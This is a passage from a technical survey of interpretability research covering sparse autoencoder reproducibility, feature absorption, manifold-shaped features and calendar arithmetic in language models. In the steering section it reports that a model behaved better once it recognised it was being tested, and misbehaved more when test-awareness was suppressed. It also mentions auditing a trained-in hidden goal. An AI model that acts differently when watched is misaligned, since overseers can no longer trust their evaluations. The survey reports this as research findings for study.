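The researchers then removed latents from the reconstruction. Unstable latents are active less often than stable ones, so to make the comparison fair, the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones. Removing the unstable latents still damaged the reconstruction and the model's next-word predictions much less than removing the stable ones. The unstable latents also tended to have simpler labels. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their labels, compared with 11% for stable latents.

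A latent can fail to reappear even if the second autoencoder has found the same part of activation space. Suppose one run finds the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), while another finds

(2, 2, −1)/3, (−1, 2, 2)/3 and (2, −1, 2)/3.

Both sets consist of perpendicular unit vectors and span the same three-dimensional space. But the highest cosine between a vector in one set and a vector in the other is 2/3, so none of them count as shared. Gerasimov and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2, where the unstable latents differed from run to run but spanned largely the same subspaces. Within those subspaces, sparsity had not removed the rotational ambiguity that kernels have.

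New dictionaries built from the latents that reappeared most often reconstructed activations almost as well as ordinary dictionaries after brief further training, so making a dictionary more reproducible need not make it much less accurate. However, all 96 runs used the same method and share its biases. For example, the sparsity penalty could favour the wrong features in every run.

### Do larger dictionaries find smaller parts?

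Researchers also choose the number of latents independently of the network. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) looked for units that were unique, complete and indivisible. They compared eight dictionaries for the same layer of GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 latents each.

To test completeness, they inserted latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. A latent that lowers the reconstruction error supplies information the smaller dictionary lacked, while one that raises the error usually duplicates something already there. In the dictionary with 1,536 latents, 657 had no close counterpart among the 768 latents of the smallest one. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and the most similar latents in the smaller dictionary had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it. The smaller dictionary's reconstruction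 error was also unusually high on text where this latent was active, so it lacked the feature.

Larger dictionaries have the opposite problem, because combining features that the network stores separately can lower the sparsity penalty. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes, with colour and shape along perpendicular directions. A small dictionary can use six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape. For a blue square, the "blue" and "square" latents both have the value 1, so the L1 penalty is 2λ. A larger dictionary can use nine latents, one for each combination. Its "blue square" latent lies along the diagonal between the two directions and reproduces the same activation with the value √2, so the penalty is about 1.41λ. Training therefore favours the nine combinations, even though the network has six features.

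Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second autoencoder on the 49,152 latent directions of a dictionary. The second autoencoder had 2,304 latents and used about four to rebuild each direction. A latent for Albert Einstein, for instance, broke down into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words that start with a capital E. Given only the labels of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

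The parts accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the original latents contain more than these sums. Even if a direction is a sum, later layers may respond to it as a unit. A network could store Einstein as "scientist plus German plus famous" and also have neurons that detect this combination. The experiment therefore shows that dictionary size affects which units we get, but not that the smaller units are the network's own. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

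### When is there a single answer?

These experiments don't show whether the autoencoders failed to find a unique answer or whether no unique answer exists. Researchers in identifiability theory try to settle this by working out which assumptions would make the answer unique.

Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, treat concepts as hidden quantities that generate the activations. If two sets of concepts would generate the same distribution of activations, no amount of data can distinguish them. Suppose an activation is Gc, where the entries of c are independent standard normal concept values and the columns of G are their directions. The distribution of activations then depends only on GGᵀ, which stays the same if we rotate the concepts. The data therefore determine the concepts only up to a rotation, just as a kernel determines its features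 only up to a rotation. Squires and Ravikumar argue that different autoencoder designs rely on different unstated assumptions to resolve this ambiguity.

Sparsity is one such assumption, but it isn't always enough. Nelson and colleagues prove that two autoencoders can have exactly the same dictionary and still disagree about which latents are active. For example, take a dictionary with the directions

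blue = (1, 0), square = (0, 1), blue square = (1, 1)/√2.

The activation (2, 1) is 2 × blue + 1 × square. It is also 1 × blue + √2 × blue square. Both descriptions are exact, have two active latents and have no negative values. The second has a lower L1 penalty, but the squared error used to train a TopK autoencoder is zero for both.

Nelson and colleagues also prove a positive result. It relies on a condition from signal processing called the restricted isometry property,

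(1 − δ)|z|² ≤ |Dz|² ≤ (1 + δ)|z|²,

where D is the matrix of latent directions, z is a sparse list of latent values and δ is less than 1. If the condition holds, turning latent values into an activation roughly preserves their length. Now suppose two lists z and z′ give the same activation. Then D(z − z′) = 0, so the left-hand inequality becomes (1 − δ)|z − z′|² ≤ 0, and the two lists must be identical. The blue-square dictionary fails the condition because blue + square − √2 × blue square is zero, although the latent values are not.

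The classical version of the condition has to hold for every possible combination of a given number of latents, which is far too many to check. Nelson and colleagues require it only for combinations that come from pairs of actual inputs. They add two assumptions so that the dictionary is identifiable as well:

- The latents must occur in varied company. Each must sometimes be the only active latent that two inputs have in common, and any two must sometimes occur in separate inputs that have none in common.
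- Within each combination, the latent values must vary freely enough.

When two autoencoders meet all these conditions, any disagreement between them, apart from order and sign, shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does.

The theory worked very well on artificial data. Nelson and colleagues generated activations from 4,096 known directions and made three changes to the standard TopK design. They allowed negative latent values, added a penalty that encourages the isometry condition, and gave the encoder five steps instead of one. They measured agreement between runs as the number of latents active in both, divided by the number active in either. This overlap rose from 0.11 to 0.997 on one dataset.

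The same changes did much less for activations from Pythia-160M, where each run had 40 active latents per token:

| Version | Reconstruction error | Overlap in active latents | Similarity of directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard TopK | 0.166 | 0.398 | 0.813 |
| With negative values | 0.177 | 0.631 | 0.873 |
| With the isometry penalty too | 0.179 | 0.526 | 0.858 |
| With the five-step encoder too | 0.148 | 0.375 | 0.797 |

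An overlap of 0.398 means two runs shared roughly 23 of the 40 active latents. Two runs of the best version shared about 31. The most accurate version had the lowest overlap, although the theorem's guarantee gets stronger as the error falls. Nelson and colleagues think the main remaining obstacle for this version is the optimisation, which settles on different solutions in different runs.

It is also unclear whether real activations meet the theorem's conditions for a unique answer. The errors in the table are far from zero. Nelson and colleagues report that the learned dictionaries approximately satisfy the isometry condition, but they measure the average deviation over groups of 80 latents, whereas the theorem needs a limit on the largest deviation. Their lowest average for Pythia, 0.114, is a good sign because it is close to the 0.10 that random directions would give. But that average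 would still allow up to eight independent ways for the latents in a group to cancel out.

### Dictionaries for untrained networks

Even a perfectly reproducible latent might not reflect anything the network has learned, as Bricken and colleagues' test with shuffled weights showed. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

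They compared each trained model with three versions that had random weights. In one, they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In another, they did the same but kept the trained word embeddings. The third was the model before its first training step. As a further control, they fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each word's embedding, so a word had no consistent representation.

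For each autoencoder, a language model wrote labels for 100 latents. It then read passages with certain words marked and used each label to judge whether the latent was active on those words. On the largest model, scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while scores for the noise control were close to chance. Measures of reconstruction accuracy were also often similar for the trained and random networks. But in the smallest models, labels for the trained network scored higher, which fits the earlier one-layer result.

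One possible explanation is that text is already sparse, because each word is absent from most positions. Suppose the input to a layer is x = Dz, where z is a sparse list of features. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which has the same sparse features along new directions. A random layer can therefore preserve features that an autoencoder can find and a person can name. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks with nonlinearities make their inputs sparser, but they did not establish which effect matters more in transformers.

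Trained networks did differ from random ones in the variety of tokens that activated each latent. Heap and colleagues measured this variety by entropy, which is zero for a latent that responds to a single token and 3 bits for one that responds equally to eight. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract features. In the random models, it stayed lower, without this rise.

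High entropy alone isn't evidence of abstraction, since the noise control had high entropy too. Its latents responded to many tokens because they had no consistent meaning. A latent that responds to many different tokens and still has an accurate label is better evidence of a learned feature. Even this test is imperfect, because eight spellings of the same word would count as eight tokens.

A high average label score is not evidence of learned computation unless it is compared with the score for an untrained network. Lin's eigenvectors needed the same comparison. Even a random network passes on information about its input words, so an autoencoder may be describing it correctly. Heap and colleagues do not conclude that autoencoders fail on trained models.

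### What a dictionary leaves out

An autoencoder's reconstruction always omits part of the activation. Adding latents reduces the error, but with diminishing returns. The table shows results for some of Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 dictionaries, all trained on 300 million tokens. The last column compares the model's prediction loss when the reconstruction replaces the activations to its loss when the activations are set to zero.

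| Latents | Reconstruction error | Prediction loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 2.72 | 91.5% |
| 3,072 | 1.89 | 95.5% |
| 12,288 | 1.46 | 97.1% |
| 49,152 | 1.21 | 97.8% |

The first fourfold increase in dictionary size cut the error by 31%, the second by 23% and the third by 17%. The larger dictionaries might have improved with longer training, so the training budget may partly explain the slowdown. But *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), a statement by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, also describes the error as significant, with no sign that it is going away.

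Google DeepMind adds that nobody knows how to interpret an error that is lower but not zero. A dictionary can have a small average error and still omit an important feature. If a model uses a feature on only one token in 100,000, leaving it out barely changes the average. Such an omission matters much more to someone looking for a rare and dangerous behaviour than to someone studying common grammar.

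A dictionary can also contain the right latent but fail to activate it on an input where it applies, which researchers call feature absorption. Paulo and Belrose describe an example from a 2024 study by Chanin and colleagues, in which a dictionary has one latent for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". On "lion", the second latent can suppress the first, even though both labels apply.

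Sparsity encourages absorption for the same reason that it encourages "blue square". The word "lion" always starts with L, so one latent can represent both facts at a lower penalty than two. The "lion" latent absorbs the L direction, and the general "starts with L" latent stays at zero on that word. The reconstruction is just as good, but the label "starts with L" now has an exception that nobody would guess from the passages where the general latent is active. Setting the general latent to zero would also leave the information about L in place whenever the word is "lion".

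Absorption probably isn't the main reason different seeds give different latents. Other research had found that absorption increases with longer training and with fewer active latents, but Paulo and Belrose found that both changes made runs agree more. They also found no absorption in their own autoencoders, although the available test had mostly been used on a different part of the network.

### Known concepts and unknown ones

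If latents were cleaner than other directions in activation space, they should work better in practical tasks. Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on autoencoders, partly in the hope that they would provide an interpretable version of any activation. Classifiers using a few latents mostly did no better on unfamiliar data than those using raw activations, although the team had predicted they would. Results were also poor for unlearning, which means removing specific knowledge or abilities from a model.

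The same problem occurs in steering. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests fell to zero, but this was misleading because the model had become much better at recognising tests and choosing the most ethical action in them. When researchers subtracted a direction for "this is a test" from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. According to Google DeepMind, the best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and autoencoders did no better.

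The problems described above make this less surprising. Someone who knows the concept can write examples that define it, then use a simple method to look for a direction that fits them. An autoencoder learns its latents without information about which concept someone will later look for, so its dictionary may contain no latent with the same boundaries as that concept. It may also split the concept among several latents or leave gaps through absorption.

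Practical tasks are also a limited test, because good performance on them is little evidence that the latents are unique. Nelson and colleagues ran a standard benchmark on the four versions in their table. All four identified known concepts with an accuracy of 0.906 to 0.909, although their overlap between runs ranged from 0.375 to 0.631. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes a similar point in its subtitle, that functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features.

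Supporters of autoencoders reply that the main use of a dictionary is to suggest concepts that nobody has thought of. Google DeepMind largely accepts this and calls autoencoders a powerful tool for finding them. It says they revealed that language models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing, and helped uncover planning, such as Claude choosing rhymes in advance.

The most convincing test of discovery is one where someone else already knows the answer. Google DeepMind describes a study by Marks and colleagues in which one group of researchers trained a hidden goal into a model, and others tried to find it without knowing what it was. Google DeepMind lists extracting a hidden goal among the successes of autoencoders. In most other cases, researchers report what the dictionary found, but we have no count of what it missed.

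Researchers can use sparse autoencoders for discovery even if the dictionary isn't unique. If a latent leads them to suspect that a model plans its rhymes, they can test this by other means, even if another run wouldn't have found that latent. But each run misses some interpretable latents that another run would have found. Pooling latents from several autoencoders would reduce this risk. Even then, as with concept vectors, failing to find a feature would be weak evidence that the model lacks it, and auditors often need to establish that a feature is absent.

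### What an intervention on a latent shows

Researchers usually respond to doubts about whether a latent is real by intervening on it, but it is much easier to find a latent that has an effect when changed than to find one that matches one of the network's own features.

Suppose the later layers of a network use only the first coordinate of an activation (h₁, h₂), and the output is 3h₁. The network's own feature is the direction (1, 0). If an autoencoder instead finds the direction (0.6, 0.8), adding it to the activation raises the output by 3 × 0.6 = 1.8, even though the direction's larger coordinate has no effect. Adding any other direction that is not perpendicular to (1, 0) would also change the output, so the result shows only that the autoencoder's direction overlaps with something the network uses.

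For the same reason, the same instruction can change an activation differently under two dictionaries. Suppose the activation is (2, 1) and the instruction is "set the first concept to zero". If the concepts lie along the axes, the result is (0, 1). If the first concept lies along (1, 1)/√2 and the second along (1, −1)/√2, the result is (0.5, −0.5). Squires and Ravikumar warn that, because dictionaries differ between runs, an intervention described in terms of concepts doesn't specify a single change to the network.

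An intervention that has no effect is also hard to interpret. Suppose the output is the larger of two latents, both equal to 1. Setting either one to zero changes nothing, but setting both to zero makes the output zero. Similarly, later components in a language model can make up for one that a researcher has removed. Google DeepMind calls this self-repair and lists it among the obstacles to a complete account of a network.

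An intervention can also have the predicted effect for the wrong reason. When researchers subtracted the test-awareness direction from Claude Sonnet 4.5, misaligned behaviour increased. The model may have stopped recognising the tests and behaved as it would in real use, or the subtraction may have disrupted it in a way that made it behave worse in general. Google DeepMind considers telling these explanations apart a core difficulty of such work. It would help to subtract random directions of the same length, and to check whether the model's behaviour also changes in situations that do not look like tests.

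A successful intervention therefore shows only that changing the activation caused the change in the output under the conditions tested. Tests on ordinary text can add evidence that the network normally uses the latent, but to conclude that the latent is the right unit, researchers also need to compare it with alternatives, such as nearby directions, parts of the latent or latents from other runs. If several do equally well, the intervention gives no reason to call one of them the network's own feature.

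A specific prediction is a stronger test than a general change in behaviour. Google DeepMind gives the example of a claim that a single direction controls whether a model refuses harmful requests. If the claim is true, removing that direction should make the model comply, and an experiment could easily show that it doesn't. But a successful prediction about one direction doesn't show that a dictionary of thousands of other latents is correct.

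### Where the laboratories stand

Google DeepMind's team has given sparse autoencoders a lower priority. In December 2025, it wrote that they are not useful enough to justify the effort the field has put into them, though it did not call them useless. The team has also moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and now prefers specific problems with measurable results. It recommends starting with simple methods, such as prompting, steering and reading a model's written reasoning, and using more complex ones only when those fail.

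The team made that decision partly because it wants its research to help make advanced AI safe, and to be useful within about ten years. It acknowledges that some of its reasoning is less relevant to people who mainly want to understand networks scientifically, although it says they too should check their ideas against objective tasks. It also doesn't rule out that the more ambitious programme could succeed with more time and investment.

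Anthropic continued to develop the method for longer. Its researchers published new work on autoencoders in June 2026, including the version trained on averages over a speaker's turn, and Anthropic's update called autoencoders a valuable tool. By the end of the year, however, the company's broader priorities had changed too. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had historically aimed to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable components. Over the previous year, it had shifted toward work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and toward research that describes model cognition at other levels of abstraction.

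Lindsey attributes the change largely to new needs. Models have taken unwanted actions against real people and computer systems, and investigators want to know what led to them. Models have also become better at solving problems without writing down their reasoning, so reading their text may no longer be enough to catch misbehaviour. Both problems call for inspecting activations, but they don't require a complete list of a network's features.

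## Are features single directions, or curves and surfaces?

A sparse autoencoder gives each latent one direction, so a latent can only measure how far an activation extends along that direction. Many concepts vary in more complex ways. For example, days of the week repeat in a fixed order, and colours vary in both hue and lightness. A network could store such a concept as a curve or surface in activation space, called a manifold, with a different position for each value.

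Suppose a network places the seven days evenly around a circle, with day j at (cos(2πj/7), sin(2πj/7)). If Monday is day 0, it lies at (1, 0), and Tuesday lies at (0.62, 0.78). Two features, the cosine and the sine, describe these activations exactly. So do seven on-off latents, one per day, each with its day's point as its direction. Both lists reconstruct the same activations, so they also give the same Gram matrix for the activations, whose entries cos(2π(i − j)/7) are 1 for a day paired with itself, 0.62 for neighbouring days, −0.22 for days two apart and −0.90 for days three apart. We therefore cannot determine from reconstruction which list the network uses.

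The L1 penalty favours the seven latents. Only one is active at a time, so their penalty is λ, while the cosine and sine have an average penalty of 1.27λ because their absolute values add up to 1.27 on average. But the penalty would be the same whatever the network did with the days.

The two descriptions make different predictions about the rest of the network. If the network uses the circle, it can compute "three days later" for every day with the same rotation, by about 154 degrees. If it uses seven separate features, it needs a table that links each day to the one three days later. The circle also includes positions between Monday and Tuesday, which might mean something.

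### What counts as one feature with several dimensions?

Any two features can be plotted on a plane, so a two-dimensional picture is not enough to show that they belong together. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, call a multi-dimensional feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two parts that meet either of these conditions:

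- The parts are statistically independent. Latitude and longitude would be an example if knowing one told us nothing about the other.
- The parts are never active together, as with a separate on-off feature for each breed of dog.

A continuous circle is irreducible. Its cosine and sine are not independent, because the sine must be 0 when the cosine is 1. Both are also nonzero at most positions. Rotating the axes does not change this, because a circle looks the same after any rotation.

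Real activations never meet these conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues use two scores to measure how close they come. The first is the smallest amount of information that the two parts share under any rotation. The second is the largest fraction of points that lie close to a single line. Seven exact points on a circle score at least 2/7 on the second, since a line can pass through any two of them. A continuous circle would score lower and so look less reducible.

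Engels and colleagues looked for candidate multi-dimensional features with sparse autoencoders, which are usually used to find single directions. They reasoned that an autoencoder would cover a circle with many similar directions, because using only two would keep both active most of the time. So they grouped latents with similar directions and looked at the activations each group reconstructed. In GPT-2, the groups for days of the week, months, and years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in the right order. They ranked 9th, 28th and 15th, respectively, out of 1,000 groups on a combined score for irreducibility.

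### Do models compute with the calendar circle?

Engels and colleagues tested this with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of the 49 weekday questions and 125 of the 144 month questions correctly. Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143 right. GPT-2 got only 8 and 10 right even though it has clear circles, so a model can have a circle without being able to calculate with it.

In the two larger models, they then moved the activation for the day or month to another position on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing the whole activation. When they tried positions all over the plane in Mistral, the answer depended on the angle. Intervening in the plane that the autoencoder's latents picked out in layer 8 also worked. The same plane still worked two layers earlier, where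 a plane fitted directly to the layer 8 activations had no effect.

These experiments show that the models read the day or month from the circle, but not that they add by rotating it. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) looked for the addition itself in Llama-3.1-8B and found that it happens elsewhere. For "six months after August", the model first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and only then converts 14 to February.

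The best evidence comes from copying part of the activation from one prompt to another. When Feucht and colleagues copied the sum from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied from month questions into ordinary sums, the model gave the expected number, or that number plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and never a month. The copied activations still distinguished 9 from 21, although both lead to September. If the model had simply rotated a twelve-month circle, it would have lost that difference.

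Much of the addition takes place in 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in layer 18. Setting them to zero cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while setting all the layer's other neurons to zero cut it only to 86%. These neurons compute with waves, as networks trained on modular addition do, but the periods are those of decimal numbers, such as 2, 5 and 10. The computation therefore does use circles, but not the circle of twelve months, and someone who had seen only that circle would have guessed the wrong algorithm.

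### Is there anything between Monday and Tuesday?

Engels and colleagues found a hint that the weekday circle is continuous. In Mistral, "very early on Tuesday" moved the activation slightly toward Monday, and "very late" moved it toward Wednesday. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) fitted smooth curves through activations and reported that distances along a curve match distances between the model's output probabilities. On this view, steering a model should mean following the curve instead of looking for a single direction.

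Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested the weekday curve in Llama-3.1-8B and came to a different conclusion. Moving the activation in a late layer, as Wurgaft and colleagues had done, changed the output smoothly. But when Gupta and colleagues moved it in layer 2, the output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly between days. The later layers seemed to pull each position toward one of seven states.

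They also looked for something that the positions between days could stand for:

| Candidate | Result |
|---|---|
| Time of day | Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. "Very rainy" moved it about as much. |
| Uncertainty between two days | Prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday" moved the activation toward the centre of the circle, along one day's spoke. |
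| Anything in ordinary web text | Once the shift common to all seven days was subtracted, activations from 32,799 excerpts formed seven clusters. |

An experiment tested what the model uses for time of day. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. An equally large move along a direction outside the circle, taken from the difference between late and early times, changed it by one to two hours. So the model does represent the time of day, but along a direction outside the circle.

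For weekdays, seven latents describe the stored values at least as well as a continuous circle does. Gupta and colleagues point out that weekdays are a hard case for continuity because there are only seven of them. Part of the step-like pattern comes from the model's scores for the seven weekday names, but some of it remains without those scores.

Seven separate features can form a circle because of the statistics of the text, even if no later layer treats them as a circle. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues noticed that when directions had to overlap, their small networks tended to put features that rarely occur together into the same small subspace. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained networks to compress lists of the words that appear in internet texts. Because some words tend to occur together, the networks arranged one-dimensional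 features into clusters of related meaning and into cycles.

### How a model knows when a line is full

The number of characters in a line is a better test, because it takes many more values than the day of the week. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku handles text with a fixed line width. To predict a line break, the model has to infer the current line's length, the maximum line length, and whether the next word will fit, all from tokens that come without character counts. Gurnee and colleagues wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line the model predicted the breaks well at every width.

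Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each character count from 1 to 150, and the averages lay along a twisting curve. Six dimensions accounted for 95% of the curve's variance. A single direction still predicts the count very accurately, with an R² of 0.985 (1 would be perfect), so accurate prediction from one direction doesn't show that a feature is one-dimensional.

They also found ten latents that tile this curve. One is active at about 35 to 55 characters, another at about 45 to 65, and the ranges widen as lines get longer. Two or three are active at a time, and blending them reproduces all 150 averages closely, apart from slight kinks near each latent's direction. This is the best case for directions as a local description. A curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch, and ten well-placed directions are enough to describe this whole curve.

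Two experiments show that the model uses the six-dimensional space. Setting the activation's component in this space to zero made predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break. In a prompt whose last line had 42 characters, replacing that component with its average for a different character count changed whether the model predicted a line break.

#### Why one dimension is not enough

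The extra dimensions let the model compare two quantities. An attention head compares tokens through inner products, and in one dimension an inner product is ordinary multiplication. No threshold on the product of count and width separates full lines from short ones. For example, a count of 42 and a width of 50 give 2,100, while a count of 80 and a width of 150 give 12,000. The second line has the larger product but also far more room left.

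In two or more dimensions, the model can rotate one curve relative to the other. If the count and the width were angles a and b on a circle, rotating the count by a fixed angle δ would give the inner product cos(a + δ − b), which is largest when the width exceeds the count by δ, whatever the width is. Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that apply this kind of rotation to the real curves. One head alone would not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, but each head uses a different offset, so together they give a precise estimate.

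The model then compares the space left on the line with the length of the next word. It stores these two numbers in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, such a boundary ranked a random position with a line break above a random position without one 91% of the time.

Gurnee and colleagues used their account to predict a mistake the model would make. Some of the counting heads also attend to the string "@@", which marks positions in listings of code changes. Inserting "@@" into ordinary prose diverted their attention and disrupted the line-break prediction. Most of the 180 two-character strings tested had only a moderate effect, and the few that disrupted the prediction badly were mostly code symbols or delimiters.

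#### Two descriptions of the same mechanism

None of these experiments shows that the latents are wrong, because the ten latents and the curve describe nearly the same activations. Gurnee and colleagues call the two descriptions dual, but the latents give a reader more to keep track of. If ten latents also described the line width, a single rotation by one head would become as many as 100 connections between pairs of latents. Gurnee and colleagues call this a "complexity tax".

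But they would probably not have found the curve without the latents. They had first searched the activations directly and made little progress, partly because they were looking for single directions and for the wrong quantities. From the latents, they learned which quantities the model tracks. But they could not tell what the latents meant by reading the passages that activated them, and the pattern became clear only when they used text with controlled line lengths. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a follow-up on openly available models, also found latents that each respond to a limited range of positions, and reports that automatic labels often miss their role in counting.

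### Do autoencoders keep curves in one piece?

The autoencoder represented the line-length curve with ten latents, arranged in order along it. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) tested whether this is typical. They distinguish three outcomes. In capture, a small fixed group of latents spans the whole curve and is active everywhere on it, like the cosine and sine for weekdays. In shattering, each latent covers its own stretch of the curve, like the seven on-off latents. In dilution, many redundant latents overlap, and no small group accounts for the curve.

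The first experiment used artificial data built from six versions each of eight known shapes, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips. Each data point was the sum of points from several of these shapes in a 128-dimensional space. TopK autoencoders with 512 latents captured the shapes best when about four latents were active. With fewer, the shapes shattered, and with many more, they were diluted. The kind of feature the autoencoder found therefore depended on the number of active latents, which the researcher chooses.

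Bhalla and colleagues then trained five types of autoencoder on Llama-3.1-8B, with 64, 128 or 256 active latents, and kept only those that explained more than 85% of the variance. They collected activations for concepts such as colours, temperatures, days and years. For each concept, they added latents one at a time, each time choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. On average, the explained variance kept rising well after the number of latents passed the number of dimensions that the shape occupied, so the autoencoders had spread the curves over extra latents. For years, some latents were active for a particular last digit, while others represented the decade.

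These results may explain some of the disagreement between training runs. A curve can be cut into pieces in many equally good ways, so two runs can find the same curve but share few latents. This fits the finding by Gerasimov and colleagues that unstable latents span much the same subspaces from run to run. But it can't be the full explanation, because Gurnee and colleagues found that dictionaries of different sizes cut the line-length curve in nearly the same places. They suspect that the start of the line acts as an anchor, and a circle has no such starting point.

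#### Why the pieces multiply

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove that some splitting is unavoidable if too few latents can be active. For example, if a feature is a circle of radius 1 and only one latent can be active per input, N evenly spaced directions leave a worst-case error of sin(π/N). With seven directions the error can reach 0.43, and getting it below 0.01 takes 315. More generally, if a feature fills d dimensions and only k < d latents can be active, the number of directions needed for an error of ε grows at least as fast as (1/ε)^((d−k)/k). If k is at least d, d directions are enough.

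The theorem assumes that the feature includes every direction within some patch of its subspace. A circle in a plane meets this assumption, but a thin curve through six dimensions does not, which is why ten latents can cover the line-length curve well.

Features can still split when more latents are allowed to be active. Dalili and Mahdavi also prove that, under an L1 penalty, adding a direction can lower the loss even when the existing ones already reconstruct the feature. As with the "blue square" latent, one diagonal direction incurs a smaller penalty than two perpendicular ones. This second result does not cover TopK autoencoders.

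### Repairs

Dalili and Mahdavi propose an autoencoder whose basic units are groups of directions. It limits the number of active groups, but all the coordinates within an active group can vary without adding to the count. When they compared representations of months in Mistral 7B, the main contributors were twelve latents in an ordinary autoencoder and two groups in theirs. The twelve latents accounted for 28% of the activity among the latents selected for months, and the two groups accounted for 67% of the equivalent total. The larger group contained the whole ring of months in calendar order. The new autoencoder also had less feature absorption, but it reconstructed activations less accurately.

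*Structuring Sparsity* (2026) applies the same idea to image models. It compares methods by description length, the amount of information needed to write down the activations with a given dictionary. All three of its block-based versions gave shorter descriptions than single directions. The blocks typically had two to four dimensions. In one block for faces, the nose and the eyes occupied different regions.

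Concepts can also break up for reasons other than curvature. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, attribute the problem to treating each patch of an image separately. A latent for grass can fail to activate on some patches in the middle of a lawn, because training doesn't reward agreement between neighbouring patches. Adding such a reward improved the recovery of known concepts in 288 of 300 artificial settings, but reconstruction was again somewhat less accurate, mostly in fine detail. The latents in this method are still single directions.

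Researchers can also keep the autoencoder unchanged and group its latents afterwards. Engels and colleagues grouped latents by the similarity of their directions, but Bhalla and colleagues found that this failed for colours, days and temperatures. Grouping latents by which ones tend to be active together, or tend not to be, worked better, though the comparison used only three latents per concept. This method also found a curve that nobody had been looking for, which tracks how uncertain a scientific measurement is. Bhalla and colleagues still regard the method as a workaround.

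### An expansion whose units are curves

If the units are curves, an activation becomes

h ≈ r₁γ₁(t₁) + r₂γ₂(t₂) + …,

with only a few terms present for any one input. Each γᵢ is a curve, tᵢ is the position on it, and rᵢ is the strength. For a surface, tᵢ is a list of two or more numbers. Bhalla and colleagues write down a similar model and call it an additive mixture of manifolds. If each γᵢ is a single fixed point, only the strength can vary, and we are back to the ordinary expansion into directions.

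For the weekday circle, γ(t) = cos(t)·v₁ + sin(t)·v₂, where v₁ and v₂ are perpendicular directions. This is still a weighted sum of features, so the activation remains linear in the cosine and the sine. But we now give the pair a single name, "day of the week", and then say where on the circle the activation lies. For a line of text, the sum might contain one term for a count of 42 and another for a width of 50.

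Grouping directions removes part of the ambiguity that kernels leave. Rotating v₁ and v₂ within their plane changes the two coordinates but not the circle, so we no longer need to decide which pair of axes is right. We still have to decide which directions belong together, and the data may allow several answers. We also have to choose the scale along the curve, since the same curve can represent a character count or its logarithm.

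Checking a name also takes more work for a curve than for a single direction. Besides predicting when the feature is active and how strongly, we have to predict the position on the curve and test whether moving along it has the effect the name implies. The line-length curve passed a test of this kind, but the weekday circle failed at points between the days.

Nobody knows how many features have to be described as curves or surfaces. Engels and colleagues found few clear examples beyond calendar concepts. They could not tell whether such features are rare, whether they have too many dimensions to recognise in a two-dimensional plot, or whether their method missed them. Gurnee and colleagues could trace their curve because they could count the characters in any text and sort the activations by that count. This approach doesn't work for a concept that nobody can measure in advance, and they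 call for methods that find these shapes automatically.

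## Can single neurons be read as named features?

Sparse autoencoders, transcoders and fitted curves all describe a network in terms of new units. A simpler option is to name the units it already has. An MLP layer in a language model computes

MLP(x) = a₁(x)d₁ + … + aₙ(x)dₙ,

where aᵢ(x) is the activation of neuron i and dᵢ is the fixed direction in which that neuron pushes the model's running total. This expansion has the same form as a transcoder, but it is exact and needs no further training. Because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, its axes are not an arbitrary choice either. Only the names are missing, and until recently most researchers thought that few neurons could have one.

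### Why researchers gave up on neurons

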